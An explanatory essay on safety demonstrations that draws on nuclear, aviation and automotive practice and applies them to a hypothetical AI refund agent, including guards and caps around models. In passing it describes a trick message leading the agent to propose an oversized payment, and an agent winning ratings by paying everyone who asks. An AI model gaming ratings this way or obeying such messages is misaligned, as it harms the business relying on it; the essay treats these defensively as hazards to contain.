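# Anticipated failures and rare combinations in safety demonstrations for AI systems

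## What a safety demonstration is and why it has two parts

A safety demonstration is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries prepare one, often called a "safety case", before a regulator or a board decides whether a system may run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides such a case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, meaning the conditions of use in which the case holds. The developer must convince reviewers, who presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, designers used to show safety simply by following product design rules. Only after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s did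 critics ask whether following these rules made anyone assess the safety of the whole system.

A safety demonstration in nuclear power or aviation has two parts. Analysts show that the system withstands a list of foreseen failures, and they estimate how likely it is that several failures, each survivable alone, will combine into an accident.

### Hazard, fault, failure, safeguard and risk

Suppose a retailer lets an AI system, the refund agent, read customers' complaints, look up their orders and pay refunds. The agent's power to pay out money is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. A fault is a defect in the system, such as an instruction that gives the wrong deadline for returns. A failure is an event, such as the agent following that instruction and refunding a coat that was returned too late. A fault can exist for months before it leads to a failure.

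A safeguard is any measure, technical or human, that stops a failure from causing harm. The retailer has two. A clerk must approve any refund above 200 dollars, and the payment software, which contains no AI, stops all refunds once the day's total reaches 5,000 dollars.

Risk is the term that people use most loosely. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, tied it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? An analyst answers with a list of triplets, one for each scenario:

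R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ a measure of the damage. The risk R is the whole list. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence, because multiplying the two hides the difference between frequent small losses and rare large ones. Suppose the refund agent pays 200 late returns a year at 40 dollars each, which costs the retailer 8,000 dollars a year. Suppose also that once in a hundred years a botched software update disables both safeguards and the agent pays out 800,000 dollars over a weekend, which also averages 8,000 dollars a year. The retailer can treat the first loss as a cost of doing business, but the second might close it down. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve, made by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their likelihoods starting from the worst. The curve gives the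 chance of suffering at least a given level of damage.

They also distinguished two ideas that are both called probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, such as the number of late returns that the agent refunds in a year. They use "probability" to mean how confident someone is. The "once in a hundred years" above is a probability in this sense, because no retailer has run a refund agent long enough to measure the frequency.

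### Two kinds of analysis

The part of the demonstration that deals with foreseen failures uses deterministic analysis, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Analysts fix a limited list of credible accidents, called the design basis, and assume that each one happens, however improbable. They also assume the worst starting state, operators who react late, and further equipment out of action. The single-failure criterion, for example, is a rule about how much further equipment to assume broken. The system passes only if the outcome stays within a fixed limit, such as a maximum fuel temperature. For example, a reactor's emergency cooling must prevent damage to the core even after a sudden breach of the cooling system combined with the worst single failure among the safety systems. Analysts assume such harsh conditions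 because a design that survives them should cope with milder ones.

For the refund agent, the analyst might assume that it grants every request, however false, and that the clerk approves everything without reading. The daily stop still limits the loss to 5,000 dollars a day. If the retailer will tolerate losing up to 10,000 dollars a day, the system passes, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate how often an agent fails in this way.

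Probabilistic analysis covers the combinations. Analysts try to list every credible chain of events that ends in harm, which for a complex plant can mean thousands, and to estimate how often each occurs and how much damage it does. They take their numbers from operating records and tests, or from expert judgement where both are lacking. They aim for best estimates instead of pessimistic ones, because an analyst who exaggerates some chains more than others can no longer tell which matter most. The result is a risk profile, such as the yearly chance that a reactor core melts, or a curve of the kind that Kaplan and Garrick described. An analysis of the refund agent would include the botched update that disables both safeguards at once. The deterministic test above missed that chain because it was based on the assumption that the daily stop works.

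### How nuclear power came to use both

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated the first American reactors, licensed them on deterministic grounds. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the AEC's successor, designers had to identify the credible events that could damage the fuel and release radiation, and equip the plant against them. These events included loss of outside electricity but not a meteor strike, which was considered possible but not credible. Engineers decided which events were credible by judgement rather than calculation.

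Attempts to calculate the risk of a catastrophic reactor accident had gone badly. In 1957 the AEC published a study of the worst case at a civilian reactor, which predicted alarming consequences but gave no realistic probability for them. A 1965 update predicted even worse consequences because reactors had grown, and the AEC hired a contractor to estimate the missing probabilities. The contractor's estimates ranged from one catastrophic accident in 10⁸ years to one in 10¹⁶ years, which is about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC did not believe the result. It attributed much of the error to accidents in which several parts fail for the same reason, because the contractor had no good way to estimate their probability. The AEC did not publish the update.

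A senator's demand to see that unpublished report helped bring about a much larger study. From 1972, Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, and Saul Levine of the AEC directed a team of more than 50 people. The team used two kinds of diagram. Event trees work forward from an initial disturbance to its possible outcomes, and fault trees work backward from a failure to the combinations that could cause it. The new US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the result in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400. The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

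The ranking of accidents has probably been more useful than that number, though the number drew more attention. Designers and regulators had concentrated on a large break in the cooling pipes, but Rasmussen's team found that small breaks contributed more to the risk. Bartel explains that the two call for different responses. A large break drops the pressure, and automatic systems can then flood the core with low-pressure pumps. A small leak leaves the pressure high, so the operators have to use other pumps.

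In 1978 a panel of seven experts heavily criticized the numbers. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but judged the stated margins of error "greatly understated". They blamed limited data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of dealing with failures that share a cause. They were also not convinced by the conclusion that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes were negligible causes of accidents. They still considered the method of event and fault trees sound, and urged the NRC to use it more. One member, von Hippel, dissented in a footnote because he doubted that anyone could use the method to show, with high confidence, that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone had already established.

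In January 1979 the NRC accepted the panel's view that nobody should use the study's absolute values uncritically, and said it did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable. It also withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, pumps failed in the secondary cooling system at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps did not work either, because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as it should, but then stuck open, and coolant escaped. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. Operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps that the core needed, and the fuel began to melt. High-pressure pumps can compensate for a small leak like the one from the stuck valve. The leak destroyed the reactor only in combination with the misleading indicator and the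 operators' mistakes.

Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, but they had not foreseen this sequence, and the pressurised-water reactor they studied was of a different make. The accident therefore supported their method and their ranking of dangers, but gave much less support to their numerical estimates. Regulators reached roughly the same conclusion. In a 1995 policy statement quoted by Bartel, the NRC called for more probabilistic analysis in all its work, as far as methods and data allowed, to complement the deterministic approach, and the fixed list of accidents stayed in force. According to the NRC (1995), plant owners were by then using probabilistic methods to look for vulnerabilities, and its own staff were using them to review advanced reactor designs.

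### What each part contributes

Deterministic analysis gives a limited guarantee that does not depend on estimates of how often things break. A plant that can withstand a pipe break will still withstand it if engineers have misjudged the frequency of pipe breaks by a factor of a hundred. But the guarantee covers only the failures on the list, and only as far as the analysts have understood how the plant will respond. Knowing that the plant passes every case also does not help anyone decide which weakness to fix first.

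Probabilistic analysis supplies that ranking and finds chains of mishaps that no one would have put on a short list, but it cannot supply a guarantee. Kaplan and Garrick considered the objection to WASH-1400 that the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the danger may lie in whatever the analysts did not think of. They conceded the point about the method and proposed adding an entry to the list, "other", to which the analyst must also assign a probability. This makes the ignorance explicit, though the figure for "other" will be less reliable than the rest. They added that the alternatives to building a reactor have unlisted scenarios too. Lewis and colleagues set a more practical standard. They held that completeness is impossible, but that an analyst can hope to show, with reasonable assurance, that the omitted chains contribute little to the risk.

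### Five industries, and the proposal for AI

Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries and report that all of them use both kinds of analysis.

| Industry | Deterministic part | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand listed accidents under worst-case assumptions | Estimated frequencies for thousands of accident sequences |
| Civil aviation | The aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off | A matrix that rates hazards by severity and probability |
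| Finance | Stress tests against fixed, severe downturns | The estimated chance of losing more than a given sum |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known weaknesses, which largely ignore how likely an attack is | Simulated losses in money per year |
| Submarines | Certification on verifiable observations, measurements and tests | Occasional estimates for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

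The last two rows fit the claim only loosely. A severity score does not show that a system withstands anything, and Touzet and colleagues call such tools only "deterministic-style". The US Navy's submarine safety programme excludes probabilities from certification because it holds that nobody can verify them. The survey better supports the narrower claim that an authority certifying a reactor, an aircraft or a submarine against catastrophe insists on fixed requirements and does not accept probability estimates as a substitute.

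Touzet and colleagues find neither part well developed for AI. Most published risk estimates measure only what a model can do, which describes a hazard but not its likelihood or consequences. They propose that developers of advanced AI adopt both parts, using estimates for most risks and deterministic proofs for the gravest harms, whose probability, they argue, must be zero. That demand goes beyond what deterministic analysis delivers in any of the five industries. A reactor that passes has been shown to withstand only the listed accidents, so some risk remains. Kaplan and Garrick held that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never eliminate it.

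Touzet and colleagues themselves conclude that the deterministic approach is unworkable for advanced AI as developers now build it. Engineers can predict how a reactor responds to a broken pipe because they designed its parts and know the physics, but developers of an AI model fit billions of internal values to data and have no comparable blueprint. A general-purpose model is also used in countless settings and may show unexpected abilities, so developers cannot draw up a complete and stable list of credible accidents. The model may find ways around a safety rule that looked well defined, and some of the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of a system, cannot be tested directly. Touzet and colleagues therefore want research into systems that can be proved safe. Estimation is also difficult, because there is little accident history to draw on and the steps in a chain often depend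 on one another.

The refund agent is an easier case. Its analyst can assume that the model does the worst thing its permissions allow, and then examine only the payment software and the clerk, without having to understand the model. It is much less clear what the worst thing would be for a general-purpose model that writes and runs its own code on the open internet.

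## Sorting failures into anticipated events and rare combinations

Analysts need a list of failures before they can decide which ones a design must withstand and which combinations call for an estimate. Listing the refund agent's failures requires a fuller description of the system. Suppose the retailer has grown and the agent now handles one million requests a day. The harm to prevent is a large wrongful payment, in which a customer receives more than 1,000 dollars that the retailer does not owe. Three safeguards replace the earlier two. A cap in ordinary code refuses any single payment above 1,000 dollars, and staff handle larger refunds by hand. A second AI model reads each conversation and blocks payments that look unjustified. A clerk must approve every payment above 200 dollars. If one request in a thousand leads to a payment above 200 dollars, the clerk must review 1,000 payments in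 an eight-hour day, or about one every 29 seconds.

### Ways of listing failures

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes back to US military procedures of the late 1940s. Engineers list the ways each part of a design can fail and work out how each failure affects the whole. The cap, for instance, can fail because a programmer typed 100,000 instead of 1,000. This error has no effect until the agent proposes a large payment. Engineers usually consider each failure with everything else working, so they get a good list of single failures but learn little about combinations.

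FMEA also works best on a system that can be divided into components. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, contrast AI models with power infrastructure. An assessor can diagram a grid's generators, lines, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a modern AI model this way. An FMEA of the refund agent must therefore treat the whole model as one component, with failure modes such as "proposes too much" and "pays the wrong customer".

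Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant pipe by pipe and applies guide words, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than", to whatever the pipe carries. The retailer's team could do the same with payments. "More" suggests a refund larger than the price, "other than" a refund to the wrong account, and "early" a refund before the goods have come back. Because the guide words apply to what passes between the parts, the team needs to know what ought to pass between them, but not how the model works. A refund has a correct amount, but there is usually no specification to check an answer against when someone asks a general-purpose model for business advice.

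Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) because accidents also happen when every part does what its designers specified. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that disappeared in 1999. Investigators concluded that its engines had most likely shut down about 40 metres above the surface, because the landing legs jolted as they unfolded and the software treated the resulting sensor signal as touchdown. No part had broken, and the software met its written requirements.

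An STPA team names the losses it wants to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls what. For every control action, the team then considers four ways in which it could be dangerous:

- The controller does not take the action when the system needs it.
- The controller takes the action when it does harm.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

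The team then works out how each could come about. For the refund agent, the obvious action to examine is "pay", which could do harm by repeating a refund the customer has already received. Suppose the order records update only overnight. A customer whose 900-dollar sofa arrived broken writes three times in one day, and the agent pays her each time. Each payment is below the cap. The second model checks one conversation at a time and rates each claim as justified. The clerk, who sees the requests hours apart, also finds each one justified. The customer now has 1,800 dollars too much, though every part has worked as specified. An FMEA could easily miss this, and STPA might miss it too if the team left the order records out of its diagram.

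Wisakanto and colleagues designed aspect-oriented hazard analysis for general-purpose AI. Assessors start from four aspects of a system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the tools, inputs and surroundings that let it act), and the parts of the world where it could cause harm. They work through five levels, from these broad aspects down to individual hazards. In bottleneck analysis, they raise one aspect to its highest plausible level and hold the others fixed. For example, if the refund agent could edit order records as well as pay, it could write the evidence for its own refunds. Assessors look separately for harm through incompetence, such as misreading a complaint, and harm through competence, such as winning excellent customer ratings by paying everyone who asks. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harm through competence to do more damage. They also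 consider it harder to predict, because ordinary performance tests measure failure at the task.

They do not claim that the list is complete, because they say it is impossible to list every way in which AI could cause harm. They propose sampling the possibilities systematically, covering more of them in less detail. The top three levels are meant to be complete, but the individual hazards at the bottom are examples that assessors must add to. Two teams using the method would therefore have the same headings but might list different hazards under them.

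Reactor designers also begin with an incomplete list. In *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, advises them to choose the first events by judgement and past experience, with help from FMEA and HAZOP. They then revise the list as they build a probabilistic model of the plant. Companies applying to build conventional water-cooled reactors could start from a list developed over decades. Designers of molten-salt or gas-cooled reactors cannot use that list, so NEI wrote a procedure for making a new one. AI developers have even less earlier work to draw on than these designers do.

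### Sorting by frequency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) groups the conditions a nuclear plant may face into plant states. The first is normal operation. Anticipated operational occurrences are disturbances the operator should expect at least once in the plant's life, such as a loss of outside power. Design basis accidents are rarer, and the plant must withstand them under the pessimistic assumptions of deterministic analysis.

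Design extension conditions are more severe than these or involve more failures. They include accidents that leave the fuel largely intact and accidents in which the core melts. They are often rare combinations of failures that designers consider serious enough to include. A typical example is the loss of outside power together with the failure of the backup generators. Designers choose these conditions using engineering judgement and both deterministic and probabilistic analysis. They must plan for them too, though they may analyse them with more realistic assumptions.

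The boundaries between these states are not entirely firm. The IAEA defines the states in words and, in an annex, reports the frequency ranges that some countries use. An IAEA training exercise for regulators, for example, uses a plant where anticipated occurrences happen more than once in a hundred years. Design extension conditions are among the newer concepts in the agency's design rules, which it revised after the 2011 accident at Fukushima. In 2016 the IAEA acknowledged that countries interpreted the new requirements differently. It published a separate guide, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, in 2024.

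NEI uses numbers to sort whole event sequences, each made up of an initiating event, the plant's response and the final outcome. The same initiating event can therefore be part of an anticipated occurrence if the safety systems work and part of a much rarer class of sequence if they don't.

| Class | Frequency per plant per year | Reference dose at the site boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 in 100 or more | 1 rem for events between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, less for more frequent ones |
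| Design basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Rises from 1 to 25 rem as events get rarer |
| Beyond design basis event | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 10,000 | Rises from 25 to 750 rem as events get rarer |

A dose of 25 rem is about a thousand times the average person's monthly dose from background radiation. The doses in the table help designers judge which sequences matter most and are not legal limits. The doses rise more slowly than the frequencies fall, so frequency multiplied by dose drops from 0.01 rem a year at the top of the design basis band to 0.0025 at the bottom of that band and less than 0.0004 at the bottom of the table. NEI thus accepts less average harm from rare, severe accidents than from more common, milder ones, in line with Kaplan and Garrick's objection to relying on averages.

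Designers derive the fixed accidents for the deterministic analysis from the middle band by taking each design basis event and assuming that only equipment classed as safety-related is available. Frequency estimates therefore help determine which accidents these reactors must withstand regardless of frequency, and a bad estimate could keep an accident off that list.

NEI's procedure requires designers to group similar sequences into a family and add up their frequencies before choosing a band. Otherwise a designer could take an accident expected once in 5,000 years, split it into ten versions according to which valve failed, and move all ten out of the design basis. In *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020), the NRC endorsed a revised version of this procedure as one acceptable method. It noted that designers must evaluate an event in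 both bands when the uncertainty range for its frequency crosses a boundary. It also warned them not to treat 1 in 2 million as a hard cutoff. Rarer sequences stay in the analysis, partly so that designers can look for "cliff-edge effects", where a small change in conditions makes the plant behave very differently.

Under these bands, almost every individual mistake by the refund agent is an anticipated event. The agent handles 365 million requests a year, so a mistake with a chance of one in 100 million per request happens three or four times a year. A mistake would have to be rarer than one in 36.5 billion requests to happen less than once in a hundred years. The result depends heavily on whether frequency is counted per agent or per customer, since a customer who makes two requests a year would regard a one-in-100-million mistake as practically impossible.

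### Sorting by severity

Aircraft engineers start from the other end. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, which it issued in August 2024, describes how manufacturers of large aircraft can show that their systems are safe enough. Engineers first classify a failure condition by its effect, from "minor" to "catastrophic", which means several deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. The class then determines how rare the condition must be:

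- Minor conditions may be "probable", or more frequent than 1 in 100,000 flight hours.
- Major conditions must be rarer than 1 in 100,000 flight hours.
- Hazardous conditions must be rarer than 1 in 10 million flight hours.
- Catastrophic conditions must be rarer than 1 in a billion flight hours.

No one should expect a catastrophic condition to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type.

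NEI and the FAA both tie severity to frequency. NEI sorts event sequences by how often they happen and then considers how much harm they do, while the FAA sorts failures by harm and then limits how often they may happen. The difference matters most when nobody has good frequency data. An engineer can often establish that losing all flight controls would be catastrophic long before anyone can say how often it would happen, and under the FAA's approach the severity class is enough to set the frequency limit.

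In addition to probability limits, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. The 2024 revision also tightened the rules on failures that go unnoticed and leave the aircraft one further failure away from catastrophe. Manufacturers must eliminate these failures where practical and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The missing cap on the refund agent is a failure of this kind, because nobody notices it on an ordinary day and it does no damage until the agent proposes a large payment.

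### Sorting by what the analysts know

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, deals with harm that arises although nothing in the vehicle has broken. A camera may work perfectly and still fail to make out a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard also covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, as some laws do. It divides scenarios into four areas by asking whether the developers know of the scenario and whether the vehicle would behave dangerously in it:

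| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The vehicle copes, and the developers have shown it | The developers must redesign the vehicle or restrict its use |
| Unknown | The vehicle would cope, but nobody has checked | The developers must search for these scenarios |

Developers try to shrink the known and unknown hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They redesign the system to make known hazardous scenarios safe, and they search for unknown scenarios to make them known. Frequency matters when developers judge the remaining risk, but it does not determine which area a scenario belongs in, so a hazard that occurs every week is still in the unknown hazardous area if nobody has noticed it.

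Wisakanto and colleagues use a similar grid for AI but ask whether people understand a risk, rather than whether it is hazardous. Their grid therefore includes risks that people understand in principle but the assessors have overlooked, such as an unusual case that no test covers. The repeated sofa refund is an example, because accountants know about duplicate payments and the retailer could have found the problem by asking one.

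The table below applies the three ways of sorting to the refund agent, with invented frequencies.

| Failure | Frequency | Class by frequency | Effect if everything else works | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message tricks the agent into proposing 5,000 dollars | Once a day | Anticipated | None, because the cap refuses it | Known |
| A faulty update removes the cap | Once in ten years | Anticipated | None until the agent proposes a large payment | Known from the FMEA |
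| The clerk approves a payment without reading | 50 times a day | Anticipated | At most a small loss | Known |
| The agent refunds one sofa three times | Once a month | Anticipated | Large wrongful payment | Unknown before the STPA |
| A trick message arrives while the cap is missing, and the second model and the clerk both pass the payment | Needs an estimate | Probably a rare combination | Large wrongful payment | Known |

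The retailer should fix the sofa problem first. It is the only anticipated event in the table that causes the harm on its own, and sorting by frequency alone would have put it in the same class as the inattentive clerk. The last row is difficult to classify. Each of its elements is on the list and the retailer should expect each to happen, but whether it should expect them together depends on how often they coincide.

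### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street there against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked hard but hit her before stopping. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

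Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. According to Exponent's analysis, which Cruise published with the law firm's report in January 2024, the taxi's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it made the taxi pull out of traffic, which is normally safer than blocking a lane. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

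Almost every element was foreseeable on its own. Pedestrians cross against the signal every day, and cars sometimes throw people into other lanes. An FMEA of the collision detector would list "wrong type of collision" as a failure mode, probably rated as having a mild effect, since pulling over after a crash sounds harmless. Engineers also knew that perception software can lose track of someone lying on the ground.

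The whole chain was much harder to foresee. An analyst with a list of 50 such elements could form more than two million groups of five, too many to examine one by one. In November 2023 Cruise reported the defect to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and recalled 950 vehicles. It estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for any one car, but if all 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years. A manager who counted miles across the whole fleet would therefore have had to class the event as anticipated.

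Engineers also didn't need to predict the whole chain to prevent its worst part. An STPA team that examined the action "pull over after a collision" would have to consider when that action does harm, and "when someone is under the car" is an obvious answer, however the person got there. This is easier to say after the accident, since an STPA of a driverless car produces a great many such statements and engineers have to decide which deserve the most work. Yet Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's software update also addressed the end of the chain by making the car stay where it was after a similar collision. The dangerous state was therefore foreseeable, even though the sequence that led to it was close to unforeseeable.

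### Failures that nobody listed

Some failures are neither on the list of anticipated events nor among the combinations that analysts can form from it. Kaplan and Garrick listed these under "other". Analysts cannot sort them individually, so a safety demonstration has to rely on a claim about the list, usually that it includes everything foreseeable. That claim is useful only if "foreseeable" is defined in a way that a reviewer can check.

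A failure can usefully be defined as foreseeable if competent analysts would find it with a stated method and a stated amount of effort. Counting only the failures a developer actually foresaw would let the developer shorten the list by not looking, while the list would be endless if it included every imaginable failure. NEI aims for similar consistency in reactor analysis, with a procedure by which "different knowledgeable parties would come to like conclusions". A reviewer can test for such agreement by giving the same system to two teams that do not talk to each other.

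The overlap between their lists also gives a rough idea of what both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards for the refund agent, the other lists 30, and 20 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all the hazards, there are 60 in total:

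N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of hazards on both. The teams have listed 50 different hazards between them, so about ten are missing. The estimate is probably too low, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. It also assumes that both teams count hazards the same way and that the set of hazards stays fixed while they work.

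Those assumptions are tolerable for the refund agent because the teams can list wrongful payments instead of strange conversations. A general-purpose model's harms don't all pass through one channel like payments, and its hazards change with every new use and release. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an advanced system might discover ways to fail that its designers never considered. They compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

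Two teams assessing such a model would probably agree on broad categories, such as help with cyberattacks or bad medical advice. They would agree much less on specific events, which a deterministic test needs. The top levels of the aspect-oriented taxonomy could satisfy the definition of "foreseeable" while the bottom level did not. A developer can narrow the problem by fixing the version of the model, the tools it may use and the people who may use it, and then listing the harmful states that those tools can bring about, as with the person under the car. The list applies only to that configuration, so the analysts have to start again if the developer later gives the model a web browser or a bank account.

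## Showing that anticipated failures are contained

Once analysts have a list of failures for a fixed configuration, they apply deterministic analysis to each one. They assume that the failure happens under the worst starting conditions and that a safeguard also fails. They then calculate or test the outcome and compare it with a limit they set beforehand. The distance between the outcome and the limit is the safety margin.

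### A broken pipe and a failed engine

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor core escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. Pumps must replace the water before the fuel overheats. Under the traditional US rules, analysts analyse breaks of many sizes, up to one that completely severs the largest pipe. They assume the reactor was running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, because its instruments might read slightly low, and they add 20 per cent to a standard estimate of the heat from the radioactive material.

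Then they apply the single-failure criterion, which means assuming the failure of the one piece of emergency cooling equipment whose loss would do the most damage. If two diesel generators each power a set of pumps and one generator doesn't start, the other set of pumps has to be enough. Designers therefore have to install at least one more set than the accident requires. Under the US rules, several failures with one cause count as a single failure, so a flood that stops both generators counts as one failure.

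Analysts calculate the temperature of the fuel's metal cladding using equations for heat and flow that engineers have checked against experiments. The cladding must stay below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), because hotter zirconium alloy reacts quickly with steam, gives off more heat and turns brittle. If the calculated peak is 1,050 °C, the margin is 154 degrees. The true margin is probably larger, because a real accident is unlikely to combine all the pessimistic assumptions, but analysts who use those assumptions together can't tell how much larger. Since 1988 the NRC has also accepted realistic calculations if analysts state the uncertainty.

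An airliner must be able to continue its take-off if an engine fails just as the aircraft becomes too fast to stop on the remaining runway. Manufacturers use flight tests to establish how well it climbs afterwards, and the tests may not depend on exceptional piloting. With one engine failed and its wheels up, a twin-engined airliner must gain at least 2.4 metres for every 100 metres forward. Airlines work out how much weight the aircraft can carry at the day's temperature and the airport's altitude. When they check for hills and buildings, they subtract 0.8 percentage points from the climb gradient, and the resulting lower path must clear every obstacle by 35 feet. After climbing for five kilometres at exactly 2.4 per cent, an aircraft is 120 metres up, but the airline assumes it is only 80 metres up, which leaves a margin of 40 metres.

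The two industries count failures differently. Take-off planners treat the loss of an engine as the single failure and assume that everything else works, whereas reactor analysts assume a broken pipe and then a further failure. A developer who claims that an AI system can withstand any single failure should therefore say whether the model's misbehaviour counts as that failure or whether the claim assumes that a safeguard fails too.

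### What replaces physical law

Engineers who have tested an aircraft at 60 and 70 tonnes can work out how it will climb at 65, because the forces on it change smoothly with weight. They can't do this with a trained model. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of an image classifier whose answer changes completely when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Testing the refund agent on a thousand complaints that it handles correctly therefore doesn't establish what it will do with the next one, even if that complaint differs from an earlier one by only a few words.

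Bloomfield and Rushby argue for putting as little trust in the model as possible. Very strong confidence in a system requires understanding why it works as well as testing it, and nobody understands a trained model that well. But engineers can understand a simple piece of conventional software, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard. If the guard can stop every harmful action, the system's safety depends on the guard, however badly the model behaves. They contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, whose supporters seek confidence in the model itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. They accept that many systems will need some of both.

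The argument depends on whether a guard can recognise danger without itself using AI. It can if a drone is safe as long as it stays within a given block of airspace, because a conventional navigation system can locate the drone and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because the guard must know where the pedestrians are, and only trained models can recognise them well. An Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018, although its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", a bicycle and "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same software's output to check the car's plans would have relied on the same errors.

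A simpler guard could brake for any solid object ahead, but this would address only one of many kinds of accident, and braking hard for an empty cardboard box would be unpleasant for passengers and for drivers behind. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest copying nuclear plants, which have three layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes when conditions drift towards the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system is meant to make shutdowns rare, and a second AI system in a car could do the same for emergency braking. Designers can also change the task, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track, where it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

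The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators have come to a similar view. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), they suggest combining AI with the simplest possible technology, so that the AI's unknown failures can't cause harm. If conventional equipment limits what the AI can output, and everything within those limits is safe, an unexpected failure may have no consequences. One reason to rely on the surrounding equipment is that, according to the regulators, no method exists for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. They also want several independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends on just one. They offer these as principles for developers to consider, and state explicitly that the paper sets neither requirements nor guidance.

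Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for the British regulator, sets out more precisely what a developer would have to show. A developer can claim that a failure of the AI is harmless, that other parts of the system will prevent the harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. The first claim is the closest to a deterministic demonstration. To support it, the developer must establish the complete range of outputs and show that the system is safe for all of them. The component's design may limit the range (a 16-bit number, for example, can take only 65,536 values), as may a cap in ordinary software or a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far.

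A cap of this kind has an advantage over a monitor that checks for mistakes, because it works the same way whether the output is right or wrong. The monitor has to detect a wrong output and then bring the system to a safe state, and it can fail at either step.

Adelard considers this approach feasible only where the outputs are simple or physical constraints apply. One reason is that every combination of outputs has to be safe, and an AI that adjusts ten settings, each with 100 positions, can produce 10²⁰ combinations. If engineers know that the danger always rises or always falls as any one setting increases, they need to check only the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of extreme settings. Establishing this requires some knowledge of the plant, so the demonstration still relies on physical law, applied to the equipment around the model.

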